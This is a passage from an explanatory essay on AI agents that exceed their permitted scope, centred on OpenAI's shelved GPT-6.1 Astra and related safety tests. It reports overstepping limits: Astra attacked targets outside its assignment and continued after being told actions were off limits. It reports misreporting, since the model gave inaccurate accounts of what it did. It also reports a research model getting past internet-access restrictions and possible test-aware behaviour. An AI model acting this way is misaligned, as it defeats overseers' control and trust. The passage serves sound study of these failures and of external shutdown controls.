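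The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar disregard for limits when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of tests. Astra sometimes continued after being told that anything not listed was off limits. It also sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope, then went ahead on the grounds that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

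AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that some of the behaviour might reflect the model's awareness that it was in a simulation. Nobody was harmed, but the model's reasoning casts some doubt on the hope that an agent which can recall a rule will follow it. The revised Spec's root-level rule to treat side effects as real even in an apparent test would cover at least the first excuse.

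### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, this was because the model, in internal tests, sometimes carried on with tasks without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called this a trade-off.

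The model had improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls laziness, which is stopping before a task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that OpenAI found it hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. One possible reason is that a score for finished tasks doesn't distinguish an agent that gives up because the work is difficult from one that stops because the next step needs permission. Training against the first kind of stopping would then also discourage the second, though OpenAI has not said whether this happened. An agent that weighed the value of permission could persist with the difficult work and still stop for the contract.

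Later releases suggest that the trade-off isn't fixed. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that operates desktop software. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about its limitations and what is blocking its work. It also did better on professional tasks in the company's own comparison, though Terra's predecessor is a different model from Astra's. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model's documents and spreadsheets follow users' directions more closely, but that is a different skill from knowing when to stop and ask.

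OpenAI has meanwhile put more controls outside the model. In a separate incident on 20 September, a research model in training got past restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of OpenAI's November post on managing frontier risk. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without access to the live internet. It has also built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is built into the systems that run the models, so individual research projects don't need their own way to shut models down. It resembles Carey's proposal for an override that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs about what people want.

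### Why the labels can't take the credit or the blame

Claude Code asks questions, and Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask them when a task is ambiguous. This behaviour is evidence that explicit transfer can work in a real product, but it is not evidence either way about whether ordinary preference labels would have had the same result. Claude has also learned from documents about its constitution, from model answers and from reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has not published how much of each went into the version people used.

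The same applies to failures such as GPT-6.1 Astra's overstepping. Raters may have favoured an agent that gets things done, but automatically scored tasks, forgotten instructions or a poorly balanced penalty for laziness could also produce an agent that carries on without permission. OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause of the regression when it shelved the model, and outsiders, with much less information, can hardly attribute it to preference labels. These failures also do not show that an assistance game would have prevented them, since neither company has reported training a deployed agent on one.

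Field data also seldom includes the user's intent. Anthropic's researchers can count the questions Claude asked, but for privacy reasons they can't read the conversations, and if Claude deleted the wrong files, the user may never have said so. In the experiments on training models to ask, the researchers knew what each simulated user wanted, so they could check whether a question had helped.

A clearer answer would require versions of one model that differ in only one stage of training, like the small Llama models tested before and after preference training. Companies have such versions, and some outsiders may soon find it easier to study them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would begin evaluating its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.
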